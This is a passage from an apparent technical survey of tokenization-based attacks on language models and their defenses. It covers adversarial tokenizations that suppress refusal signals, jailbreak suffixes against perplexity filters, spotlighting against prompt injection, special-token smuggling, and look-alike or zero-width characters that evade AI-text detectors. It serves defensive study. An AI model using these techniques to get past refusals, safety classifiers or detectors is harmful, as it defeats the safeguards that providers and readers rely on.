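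Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, found that splitting a single token usually does little harm to a model's predictions. They split single tokens at 526 places in twenty sentences and measured how well a 7-billion-parameter model could still predict a given continuation. The median split raised the surprise of the continuation by only 0.11 nats, and 39% of splits lowered it, but a few raised it much more, by up to 4.02 nats. When they added up to 20 splits to a sentence, the continuation became harder to predict for all sixteen sentences in that test. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) found a similar pattern in further training with BPE-dropout. Performance on some tasks stayed fairly stable at moderate dropout rates, but high rates caused problems.

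A provider that uses both a perplexity filter and random retokenization should run the filter first. A string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations, so no single tokenization can be more probable than the string. If a word has two tokenizations, with probabilities of 0.8% and 0.2%, its total surprise is 4.6 nats. A filter that scores only one tokenization would compute 4.8 nats from the first or 6.2 from the second. Models put most of the probability on the canonical tokenization, so the error is usually small when the filter scores that one. After random retokenization the error can be large, and a threshold set on normal prompts is no longer suitable.

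Jain and colleagues suggested applying BPE-dropout during training, so that models learn to refuse harmful requests however the tokenizer splits them. Wolf and colleagues proved that randomizing only the prompt's splits leaves the best possible model unchanged. If training also randomizes the answer's splits, the model has to predict them, and the lowest achievable loss rises by their entropy. For the word "hug" at a dropout rate of 40%, the increase is about 1.08 nats each time the word occurs.

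Wolf and colleagues then trained models to behave the same way when the same prompt was split into different tokens. The models became more resistant to unusual tokenizations but lost some benchmark accuracy. Only one version of the training, which made the model's internal state at the end of a retokenized prompt match its state after the normally tokenized one, helped all three models against adversarial suffixes. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that BPE-dropout also helps a small Llama model handle unusual tokens in word games. The right dropout rate is hard to choose because the same rate produces different numbers of splits in different texts.

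Breaking up tokens can also help against readable attacks. Shi and colleagues tested spotlighting on Gemini, which inserts a special token every eight characters into text from untrusted sources and tells the model not to obey instructions there. Their experiments indicated that spotlighting worked mainly by disrupting the attack's tokenization. It roughly doubles the untrusted text's token count, and they expected it to fail in Chinese and Japanese, where one character can carry the meaning of a word. Random retokenization alone is less reliable. In *h4rm3l* (2024), some attacks kept a high success rate against it, and combining it with rephrasing worked best against almost all of them.

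### Attacks with ordinary perplexity

Later attacks often use fluent text, whose perplexity overlaps with that of ordinary prompts. Shi and colleagues found that the filter did poorly against the readable attacks in their tests. Mura and colleagues' attack produces short, fluent prompts. Their best windowed filter reduced its success rate only from 74.8% to 66.7% on Vicuna-13B and from 87.4% to 83.7% on Qwen-7B.

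However, perplexity filters sometimes catch readable prompts too. Some attacks have a language model rewrite a request repeatedly, which tends to produce long prompts with an occasional odd passage. The same filter cut the success rate of one such attack on Qwen-7B from 69.8% to 20.1%. Averaging perplexity over the whole prompt would probably have missed many of those passages.

In *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), a perplexity filter flagged no jailbreaks in 3,000 records. But that total matches 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds, so the records are not 3,000 independent cases. Pratap and colleagues also defined the attacks they studied as fluent text with perplexity in the normal range, which makes a low detection rate almost inevitable. However, the prompts came from more than 40 public sources, and nobody had optimized them against a filter.

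Unreadable suffixes have also become harder to stop. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that when GCG also had to keep perplexity low, it soon worked no better than the plain request. They took this as a sign that text is much harder to optimize than images, but warned that better search methods might appear. Boreiko and colleagues tested such a method a year later. Their filter stopped nearly all of the attack's original prompts. After they adapted the attack to the filter, its average success rate across ten models was 82%, compared with 89% without the filter.

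On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, which resisted better than most models, three filters each lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 62%. The filters were a simple word-pair model, a windowed language-model filter and a whole-prompt one. They differed mainly in how much computation the attacker needed, which rose by about half with the word-pair model and sevenfold with the other two.

Jain and colleagues argue that a defense has value if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, because computation is the main limit on a real attacker. But Boreiko and colleagues think that attacks needing a lot of computation give a false sense of security, because a test with a fixed compute limit may stop before it finds an attack that exists. A sevenfold increase in computation would deter some casual attackers, but it is small for anyone with serious resources. A stricter threshold, at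 which the word-pair filter rejected 5% of ordinary text, had a larger effect and kept the attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B below about 25%.

Jain and colleagues suggested passing high-scoring prompts to other defenses instead of discarding them. This would make false alarms less harmful and allow a stricter threshold, but the filter would still miss fluent attacks that score like ordinary prompts, so the other defenses would never receive them.

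## Experiments with non-canonical tokens for unchanged text

Random retokenization is a usable defense only because language models can still process words split into unfamiliar tokens. Anyone who controls the token IDs can use the same ability to give a model ordinary text in a tokenization absent from its training data.

### Benchmark scores with unfamiliar tokens

Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models the questions from 20 benchmarks in three forms. The first was canonical. For the second, they drew at random from all the tokenizations that split the canonical tokens further. The third used one token per character. The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept on average:

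| Model | Random tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The effect varies widely between models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, random tokenization lowered Qwen's accuracy from 87.3% to 81.2% and OLMo's from 73.9% to 50.8%. The averages slightly overstate the models' robustness because they don't correct for guessing. On Winograd, where each question has two options, splitting the text into single characters lowered Qwen's accuracy from 72.4% to 45.8%. This counts as keeping 63% of the score, although random guessing would average 50% accuracy.

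All three models kept more of their performance when they wrote an answer than when they only picked an option. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the models write in canonical tokens, so they soon have normally tokenized text to build on.

On some tasks, an unusual tokenization even helped. These are the accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B in percent:

| Task | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
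| Counting letters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choosing the right description of a program | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5 | 70.2 |

The first three tasks used one token per character. For arithmetic, the researchers only regrouped the digits. Llama's tokenizer groups them in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000", "0". Grouping from the right gives "1", "000", "000", which matches the thousands and millions. The researchers chose these tasks because they expected the tokenization to matter, so the gains don't suggest that single-character tokens are better in general.

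Most of this evidence comes from English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested models in 27 languages on six tasks and found that robustness varied widely with the language, the model and the task. They also concluded that robustness does not simply result from a model being stronger. The stronger models were more robust in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but three models are too few to establish a general pattern.

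### How models put the words back together

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models text split into single-character tokens. At each layer, they checked whether they could recover the word tokens of the canonical version from the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes for each token). At the best layer, they recovered between 51% and 97% of those tokens, depending on the model and the benchmark.

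To test whether the models use these recovered words, the researchers removed the matching component from the hidden states. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed it from the early layers onward, but hardly at all when they started late. Blocking information exchange between letters of the same word in the early layers also reduced word recovery and accuracy. The models therefore seem to reassemble words early and then process them much as usual.

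Recovery scores do not explain why some models lose less accuracy than others. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B had a recovery score of 54% and lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B had a score of 70% and lost 35.8 points.

Part of this ability develops before instruction tuning. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through training and found that canonical and non-canonical versions of a prompt produced increasingly similar hidden states in the early and middle layers, but increasingly different ones in the last layer.

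Zheng and colleagues found that a Llama base model, which has had no instruction tuning, could repeat an oddly tokenized word correctly 91% of the time, but base models produced garbled text when they had to continue from such tokens. Neither the base model nor its instruction-tuned version could reliably tell an oddly tokenized word from a real misspelling. The researchers explain the garbled text by proposing that both kinds of model treat the prompt as full of typos, but a base model continues in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer in normal prose whatever the question looks like.

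### Why refusals can fail

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, found that non-canonical token sequences can weaken both a model's refusals and the classifiers meant to detect harmful requests. They suspect that models see enough text in pretraining to understand many tokenizations of the same text, but that safety training uses far less data and so carries over to them less well.

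Wolf and colleagues tested this idea inside OLMo-2-7B. They trained two simple classifiers, known as probes, on the model's internal state at the end of canonical prompts. One separated harmful from harmless requests, and the other identified the topic of a harmful request. They then applied both probes, unchanged, to 63 other harmful prompts:

| Tokens | Harmful requests recognized | Topics identified |
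|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76% |
| Random, with as many extra tokens as the attack | 60% | 57% |
| Chosen by the attack | 32% | 59% |

Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time. The attack damaged the topic signal no more than random splitting did, but it suppressed the refusal signal much more. The model could still process the request, but the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal was missing.

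When the researchers added that signal back, the model refused 79% of the attacked prompts that it had previously answered unsafely. A random change of the same size produced no refusals. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though only in one model. Adding the signal also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts, so doing this is not a practical defense.

### Consistency training and its cost

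Wolf and colleagues propose the training mentioned in the previous section as a remedy and call it consistency training. A frozen copy of the model receives each prompt in its canonical tokenization, while the copy being trained receives random tokenizations of the same prompt. The training penalizes any difference between the two copies. One version compares the probabilities they assign to each token of an answer, and another compares their internal states at the end of the prompt.

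The table shows the success rate of Geh and colleagues' attack on 200 harmful requests before and after training. It also shows the change in three benchmark scores, in percentage points. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | What the training compares | Attack success | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Probabilities | 40.0% → 2.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
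| OLMo-2-7B | Internal states | 40.0% → 3.8% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Probabilities | 32.0% → 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Internal states | 32.0% → 1.5% | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Probabilities | 38.5% → 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Internal states | 38.5% → 4.0% | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |

The performance loss is tolerable on OLMo but severe on the two smaller models. After training on internal states, Gemma solved about 20% of the math problems, down from 74.5%, and 29% of its answers to a set of safe prompts were degenerate, such as a single repeated token. A third version, which compares internal states throughout the answer, did less damage. On Llama, it reduced attack success to 0.5% and lowered scores by 0.5 points on MMLU, 2.4 on GSM8K and 13.3 on IFEval.

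OLMo refused safe requests that sound dangerous about as often after training (6.8% or 6.4%, depending on the version) as before it (6.5%). The training needs no labels or model answers written by people, but its prompts must include harmful ones. When it used only harmless prompts, the attack still succeeded 31.5% of the time.

The exact success rates are uncertain. An automatic judge labelled answers as unsafe, and when the researchers checked 56 of those answers by hand, only 39 were clear cases of harmful compliance. Success rates were lower throughout with a second judge, but they also fell sharply after training.

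Robustness to unusual tokens does not guarantee robustness to other attacks. Training on probabilities raised the success rate of one adversarial-suffix attack on Gemma from 46.5% to 73.5%, but it helped OLMo resist typos. Random character substitutions raised the untrained model's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%, while the trained models stayed at or below 1%. Typos remain a problem even for a service that accepts only text, because they change the text itself.

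### Text and token IDs as input

A detector that receives only text always works from the canonical tokens. The same applies to a chat service that accepts only text, and Geh and colleagues acknowledge that such a service rules out their attack. The service can still create non-canonical sequences by accident if it tokenizes two pieces of text separately and then joins the token lists. For example, if one piece ends in " no" and the next begins with "body", the model receives two tokens instead of the single token " nobody". Joining the text before tokenizing it avoids this.

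If a service that accepts token IDs receives 83 and 258, which spell "the" in GPT-2's vocabulary, it can decode them, encode the text again and continue with the result, 1169. Alternatively, it can compare 1169 with the IDs it received and reject the input because they differ. This comparison is the round-trip check from the first section, τ(κ(s)) = s.

If the service re-encodes the input, it should do so before the input reaches either the filter or the model. A filter that re-encodes only its own copy will score the text correctly, but the model will still receive the unusual tokens, and the filter's verdict will be weak evidence of how the model responds to them.

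Neither option protects an open-weight model that people run on their own computers, because they can remove the check. Consistency training is harder to remove because it changes the weights, but a determined user could retrain the model.

### When several IDs spell the same string

Geh and colleagues object that re-encoding fully solves the problem only if each string has a single ID. In Gemma 2, IDs 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". They counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

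Re-encoding still works despite these duplicates. Whichever ID for "q" someone sends, the encoder receives the letter "q" and returns its usual token. The service loses the record of which ID the person sent, but for ordinary text this hardly matters, since both IDs stand for the same letter. Rejection also works, because a sequence with the unusual ID fails the comparison.

The counts also overstate the problem. Many vocabularies contain single-byte tokens for spelling rare characters. Of the 256 possible bytes, 128 are only parts of characters, and each of these decodes to the same replacement symbol when it stands alone. Together with a token for the symbol itself, that makes 129 tokens with the same output, or 129 × 128 / 2 = 8,256 pairs. The remaining 125 pairs in Gemma 2 could be ordinary characters, like "q", that have both a normal token and a byte token. This breakdown is inferred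 from the total, but it would also explain how Llama 3 can have more than twice as many pairs as tokens. Fewer than 800 fragments that all decode to the replacement symbol would produce that many pairs.

Most of these pairs stop conflicting once the decoder joins the bytes into complete characters. A service should therefore decode the whole sequence at once instead of token by token. If some bytes still don't form a valid character, the input is not valid text, and the service can reject it.

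Some tokenizers also alter the text before they encode it. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (2025) notes that encoding and then decoding a string does not always return the original. For example, a tokenizer that lowercases text would turn "Hello" into "hello". A check that compares strings would raise a false alarm, but one that compares tokens would not, because "hello" encodes to the same tokens as "Hello".

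### Special tokens

Special tokens, such as the marker that ends a user's turn, need separate treatment because their function depends on the token ID. Someone can also type a marker's name as ordinary text. If the decoder prints the marker's name, the real marker and the typed name become the same string, so the encoder can't tell them apart. Depending on its settings, it will either turn the typed name into a working marker or turn the real marker into plain text.

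The documentation for Google's Gemma library shows that the first outcome is possible. The vocabulary has 99 unused tokens that developers can name for their own use. Once a developer names one, encoding text that contains the name returns the special token's ID.

The service is safest when it inserts all its markers itself and rejects any from users. It can then re-encode only the ordinary text between the markers, with special-token recognition switched off.

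### False alarms from rejection

Rejecting non-canonical sequences also blocks some legitimate input, because models sometimes generate such sequences. This matters when an application stores a conversation as token IDs and sends it back with each new message. At the 10.3% rate that Chatzi and colleagues measured for short Swahili texts from a Llama model, a conversation with ten such answers would have about a 66% chance of containing at least one non-canonical sequence, if the answers were independent. At the English rate of 0.2%, the chance would be about 2%.

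Training can make models write far more non-canonical tokens. Wolf and colleagues also trained models on answers with randomly split tokens, as some earlier methods do. Even with fairly light splitting, 5.9% of the model's output tokens were non-canonical, so almost every 100-token answer would fail the check. With heavier splitting, the rate reached 92%. Consistency training, which changes only the prompt's tokens, kept the rate below 0.1%.

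A provider can also prevent the false alarms by restricting the model to canonical tokens at each step of generation. Chatzi and colleagues did this and found that it had little effect on speed or performance. Vieira and colleagues developed an efficient test of whether a BPE sequence is still canonical as it grows, so the program does not have to retokenize the whole text after every token.

Re-encoding is the better choice for most services because it accepts all of this innocent input. The exceptions are services whose watermark needs the exact tokens the model generated, such as Bileve, whose signatures rarely survive retokenization. A provider that wants to verify such a watermark from its own records has to keep the original token IDs.

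## Tests of AI-text detectors on altered characters

Altered characters can mislead an AI-text detector that accepts only text, but unusual token IDs cannot. A character edit made without the key usually lowers a green-list watermark score, but it can either raise or lower an AI-text detector's score. The same edit may therefore hide a machine-written essay from one tool and make another tool flag a person's writing as machine-written.

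### Likelihood detectors can move in either direction

The simplest likelihood detector scores a text by the average log-probability of its tokens. This score is the negative logarithm of the text's perplexity. Machine-written text tends to have lower perplexity, so it tends to score closer to zero.

In a constructed example, a machine-written text and a human-written text each have 20 tokens. The machine text has an average log-probability of −2 nats per token, the human text averages −3, and the detector flags any text that averages above −2.5. An attacker replaces letters in three one-token words of the machine text with look-alike characters, which splits each word into three tokens that average −5. The machine text now has 17 tokens at −2 and nine averaging −5, so its overall average falls to −79/26, or about −3.0, and the detector no longer flags it.

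Suppose someone instead inserts an invisible character after every letter. Each letter becomes a separate token, with an average log-probability of −2 in the machine text and −2.3 in the human text. Each invisible character adds two more tokens, which become predictable after a few repetitions and average only −0.05. The machine text's average rises to (−2 − 0.05 − 0.05)/3 = −0.7, although its total surprise has grown from 40 to 210 nats.

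| Version | Machine text | Human text | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | −2.0 | −3.0 | Machine text only |
| Look-alikes in three words | −3.0 | −3.7 | Neither |
| Invisible character after every letter | −0.7 | −0.8 | Both |

The usual explanation is that look-alikes evade detectors by creating more tokens with lower probabilities, which accounts for only the second row. Creo and Pudasaini illustrate this explanation with a short text in which replacing 10% of the characters changed 70% of the tokenization and lowered the log-probabilities.

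The effect on Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars is harder to predict because both correct for how predictable each position is. Suppose a model gives the next invisible fragment a probability of 99% and gives a single alternative the other 1%. The fragment's log-probability is −0.01, and the model's expected log-probability at this position is −0.056. Fast-DetectGPT is based on the difference, which is only 0.046, so a fragment that greatly raises a plain average of log-probabilities has little effect on its score. Binoculars divides the text's surprise by an expected surprise, and a predictable fragment reduces both. The net effect on either score depends on the remaining tokens and on which language models do the scoring.

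### Trained classifiers and unfamiliar tokens

If a classifier's training examples contain no look-alike or invisible characters, it has not been trained to label text full of them.

Creo and Pudasaini looked for this effect in the ArguGPT detector. They removed its final classification step and compared its internal representations of academic abstracts before and after replacing 10% of the characters with look-alikes. In a two-dimensional plot, the original human and machine-written texts formed separate clusters. The altered texts formed a third cluster away from both, with human and machine-written texts mixed together. Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, but this one is consistent with the detector's results. Its classifications had no correlation with the texts' true origins once as few as 5% of the characters were look-alikes.

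### Tests from 2020 to 2024

*Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (Wolff and Wolff, 2020) tested OpenAI's RoBERTa detector on 5,000 texts by GPT-2. The detector caught 97.44% of the unedited texts. *Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Neural Text Detectors* (Fishchuk and Braun, 2023) reports that look-alike characters and spelling mistakes both significantly reduced this rate.

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, ran a much larger comparison, with twelve detectors and over six million texts from eleven language models. They set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 5% of human texts. One condition replaced every letter that had a convincing look-alike. Another put a zero-width space before and after every visible character, and a third added extra spaces at a fifth of the gaps between tokens. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts that eight of the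 detectors caught:

| Detector | Unaltered | Look-alikes | Zero-width spaces | Extra spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RoBERTa (large) | 56.7 | 21.3 | 99.9 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT answers | 44.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| RADAR | 70.9 | 59.3 | 82.2 | 66.1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 73.6 | 51.4 | 98.9 | 64.4 |
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 37.7 | 99.1 | 70.1 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
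| Originality | 85.0 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 84.9 |
| Winston | 71.0 | 26.3 | 25.0 | 46.8 |

RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model designed to evade it. The last three detectors are commercial services, which the researchers queried in January 2024. The scores on unaltered text are fairly low because RAID includes text from models whose output is hard to detect. Binoculars, for example, detected 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts but only 45.2% of those from MPT, an open model without chat training.

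Zero-width spaces led one of the two RoBERTa classifiers to flag almost every text as machine-written and the other to flag none, although both are built on the same kind of network. Dugan and colleagues noticed that these characters tend to make a detector give every text the same verdict. Their table counts only machine-written texts, so a detector that flags everything containing a zero-width space appears to improve.

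Creo and Pudasaini altered human texts as well. They ran six AI-text detectors and a watermark detector on five datasets, each with 1,000 human and 1,000 machine-written texts, and replaced 5% to 20% of the characters or every character that had a look-alike. They measured the correlation between verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information:

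| Characters replaced | None | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | All possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Replacing 5% of characters caused most of the damage to detection. If replacements are random, this alters about 23% of five-letter words. Ghostbuster declined the most gradually. On student essays, its correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.73 at 5%, 0.51 at 10% and zero at 20%. Binoculars fell from 0.91 to 0.22 at 5%.

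A correlation of zero can mean that a detector calls everything human or that it calls everything machine-written. As the number of replacements grew, four of the six AI-text detectors labelled more texts human. DetectGPT and Ghostbuster also did so at first, but at higher replacement rates they labelled almost everything machine-written. Higher perplexity would explain only the shift towards "human". Some other common measures can hide the failure of a detector that gives every text the same label. For example, a detector that flags every text in a balanced dataset catches all the machine-written ones and is right half the time, which gives it a respectable-looking F1 score of 0.67.

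Creo and Pudasaini kept each detector's default threshold, which worked poorly for two of them. On unaltered text, OpenAI's detector had correlations between −0.21 and 0.47, and DetectGPT had correlations between 0.14 and 0.44, so the edits could not lower their accuracy much. On news articles, DetectGPT's correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.34 when look-alikes replaced 15% of the characters. The edits had probably shifted the scores so that the default threshold separated human and AI text better.

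### A RoBERTa classifier in 2026

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, repeated the look-alike test on a RoBERTa classifier trained on M4, a collection of human and machine-written texts. The classifier detected 100% of the machine-written texts when they were unaltered. Replacing 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, made it miss 13% of them. It missed 32% at a replacement rate of 10% and 41% at 20%. Replacing 30% of the characters had no further effect.

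Creanga and Dinu attribute the drop to rare or unknown tokens that the classifier's learned statistics do not cover. RoBERTa's tokenizer, like GPT-2's, builds tokens from bytes, so these tokens would be rare rather than unknown.

The 59% figure is weak evidence about detectors in current use. It comes from one English-only classifier built on a 2019 network, and most of the machine-written text came from one older model, BLOOMZ. The paper does not state how many texts the look-alike test used. Binoculars did worse than guessing on the project's data even without edits (AUC 0.217), which suggests that the texts or the set-up were unusual.

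The threshold is an even larger problem. At the default setting, the classifier flagged 76.3% of human-written research abstracts, so it was more likely to flag an unaltered human abstract than a machine-written text with look-alike characters. A very strict threshold removed these false alarms, but the classifier then caught only 1.2% of unaltered machine-written text. Creanga and Dinu found no threshold that worked well. This is hard to reconcile with the AUC of 1.000 they report for research papers, since a detector with perfect ranking must have a threshold that separates human from machine-written text. The test is evidence that look-alikes still affect classifiers of this type, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

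### Missed machine texts and wrongly flagged human texts

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured both kinds of error separately. They took 720 machine-written and 1,440 human texts from RAID and set each of nine detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. They then made the same edits to both groups without changing the thresholds. These are the percentages flagged:

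| Detector | Machine, unaltered | Machine, look-alikes | Human, look-alikes | Machine, zero-width | Human, zero-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74 | 16 | 0 | 80 | 62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 58 | 23 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 small) | 38 | 61 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Lastde | 41 | 69 | 71 | 22 | 10 |
| Average log-probability | 21 | 11 | 0 | 95 | 98 |
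| Average log-rank | 23 | 10 | 0 | 79 | 81 |
| RADAR | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT answers | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lastde analyzes the sequence of token probabilities as a time series, and log-rank uses each token's position in the model's list of likely next tokens instead of its probability.

In this test, look-alike characters helped AI text evade Binoculars and posed no risk to human writers. Zero-width spaces had the opposite effect. Binoculars flagged 886 of the 1,440 human texts with zero-width spaces, compared with 6 of the 720 unaltered human texts that Shill and Nandi had set aside for checking. Plain log-probability flagged nearly everything, as in the constructed example.

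Altering only the machine-written texts in a test can make this failure look like a gain. When only those texts contained zero-width spaces, the AUC for average log-probability rose from 0.752 to 0.996, but it was 0.576 when the human texts contained them too. Shill and Nandi found 39 combinations of detector and edit that seemed to raise the AUC across two collections, RAID and DetectRL. None of these gains remained significant when they altered both groups of texts. The edits included paraphrasing and word changes as well as character edits.

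On DetectRL, the two simplest detectors flagged all 1,440 human texts containing zero-width spaces. Lastde flagged 68% of them, compared with 10% on RAID, while Binoculars flagged 31%, half its rate on RAID. The false-alarm rate for the same edit and detector can therefore vary greatly between collections.

The test put zero-width spaces around every visible character. Human text can pick up unusual characters through formatting or copying, but rarely in this pattern. The risk to a human writer whose essay contains three stray invisible characters is much smaller than in this test, but the study did not measure it. In the constructed example, the score rises because the invisible characters form a pattern that becomes predictable to the model. A few isolated ones would be more likely to lower the score.

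Ordinary spelling mistakes caused hardly any extra misses or false positives. When Shill and Nandi tested RAID's misspellings, which change about 1% of the words, Binoculars still caught 72% of machine-written texts. A character attack in DetectRL did far more damage, cutting detection by Binoculars from 73% to 25%. The attack did not increase false positives, and in both tests no detector flagged more than about 1% of human texts.

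### Why the same edit has different effects

**Input cleaning** probably explains GPTZero's results in RAID. It caught 66.2% of texts whether they contained look-alikes, zero-width spaces, extra spaces or extra paragraph breaks, as one would expect if it converts all four versions to the same text before scoring. A later paper by the company, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), confirms that the service first cleans and reformats documents, for example by removing unnecessary whitespace. Originality was almost unaffected by extra spaces but missed more than 90% of texts with look-alikes or zero-width spaces, so any cleaning it did at the time evidently did not cover those characters.

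Pangram, another commercial detector, took part in a public competition on RAID. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, report that it normalizes all incoming text. With thresholds that flagged 5% of human texts, Pangram caught 99.3% of machine-written texts, whether they were unaltered, had zero-width spaces or had extra spaces. Look-alike characters reduced this to 91.9%, so its normalization or its training did not fully cover them. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a newer research detector, also removes zero-width and extra spaces before scoring.

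**The tokenizer** can do some of this cleaning by itself. Two entries in the competition used no cleaning designed to counter attacks and had not trained on altered text. One caught 57.1% of texts both with and without zero-width spaces, and the other caught 56.5% of both. Swapping upper- and lower-case letters didn't change either rate. A tokenizer that deletes invisible characters and ignores case would produce these results, but it would not help against look-alike characters, which reduced detection to 3.0% and 3.6%.

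Detectors with the same tokenizer can still disagree, because the language model used for scoring also matters. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL split text in the same way, but Fast-DetectGPT flagged 70% of human texts with look-alike characters when it used the small model and 13% when it used XL. Shill and Nandi also ran Fast-DetectGPT with a pair of Falcon models, which separate unaltered texts slightly better than GPT-Neo does. The share of human texts flagged because of zero-width spaces was 2% with GPT-Neo and 99.9% with Falcon. They conclude that stronger detectors falsely flag more altered human texts. The comparison does not prove this, because Falcon and GPT-Neo also use different tokenizers, and the larger GPT-2 model produced fewer false flags than the smaller one.

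The choice of models may also explain a conflict between the two studies. In RAID, Fast-DetectGPT caught 98.9% of machine-written texts with zero-width spaces, while Shill and Nandi's GPT-Neo version caught 6%. Their stricter threshold cannot explain the gap, because a detector that catches 98.9% at a false-positive rate of 5% must have an AUC of at least 0.94, and they measured 0.69. RAID used GPT-Neo to score the text and GPT-J to supply the expected probabilities, while Shill and Nandi used GPT-Neo for both.

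**Training on altered text** helps when the edits are known in advance. Teams in the RAID competition had the benchmark's training data and the code that produced the edits. Leidos's best entry, a set of small RoBERTa-type classifiers, caught 97.3% of texts with look-alike characters and 92.7% of those with zero-width spaces. The four Leidos versions differed only in how they handled classes during training. All four caught about 99% of unaltered texts, but they caught between 78.8% and 92.7% of texts with zero-width spaces, so accuracy on unaltered text was a poor predictor of robustness.

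Such training can also lead a classifier to treat the alterations themselves as a sign of machine writing. This may have happened with another team's RoBERTa classifier, which caught 81.3% of unaltered machine-written texts but 100% of those with zero-width spaces. The competition scored only machine-written texts, so it did not test whether the classifier would also flag a human text that contained these characters. Developers can avoid this problem by making the same edits to the human and machine-written training examples.

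Adversarial training against one kind of attack doesn't necessarily protect against others. RADAR was trained against a paraphraser, which rewrites sentences but does not substitute look-alike characters. GPTZero's developers describe training against paraphrasing prompts, paraphrasing models, commercial rewriting services and targeted word replacement. None of these attacks involves unusual characters, so GPTZero's robustness to them in RAID probably came from cleaning the input text.

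**The threshold** can determine whether a detector catches altered texts. RADAR caught 82.2% of texts with zero-width spaces in RAID, at a false-positive rate of 5%, but none in Shill and Nandi's test, at 1%. Their AUC of 0.96 for altered machine texts against unaltered human ones helps explain the difference. If all the altered texts scored nearly the same, above about 96% of human texts, a threshold that flags 5% of human texts would catch them all and one that flags 1% would miss them all. RAID also set a separate threshold for each type of text, which could explain why RADAR missed some texts there.

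A threshold set on one kind of document may fail on another, even without edits. At the threshold that flagged 1% of full-length human texts, RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words. An experiment on short altered texts therefore needs unaltered texts of the same length for comparison. Otherwise, errors caused by the short length could be mistaken for effects of the edits.

### Newer versions of Pangram and GPTZero

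Commercial detectors change often, and GPTZero rightly objects on its *AI Detection* page to tests that do not name the version used. The RAID results apply to GPTZero as it was in January 2024. The competition organizers published their results in January 2025, so those results apply to a version of Pangram from before then. By early 2026, Pangram had reached version 3.1 for English.

More recent tests mostly use unaltered or rewritten text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the web pages that AI search engines cite, checked both services on 200 human texts from RAID and on new texts from three recent language models. Neither service made an error, but zero false alarms in 200 texts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. The human texts were also not an independent sample for Pangram, because the company had used RAID's training data.

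Rewriting still caused serious problems for detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports tests on 2,568 texts processed by Undetectable AI, a commercial service that rewrites text to avoid detection. On texts from 2023 to 2025, the rank correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores fell from 0.736 to 0.188, and Pangram's average score dropped to between 0.03 and 0.04. The rewritten texts had fewer long words and a less varied vocabulary, and cleaning the characters could not reverse these changes in wording.

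## Whether normalizing text before detection restores the signal

Text normalization can reverse many character edits but not changes of wording, and it takes about a millisecond per document. The detector normalizes only its own copy, so a mistake can make the detection score less accurate but doesn't change the published text.

### The condition for recovery

Call the normalizer N, the text that the model wrote x, and the edited text x′. The detector tokenizes N(x′) instead of x′. It recovers the whole watermark if

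N(x′) = N(x)

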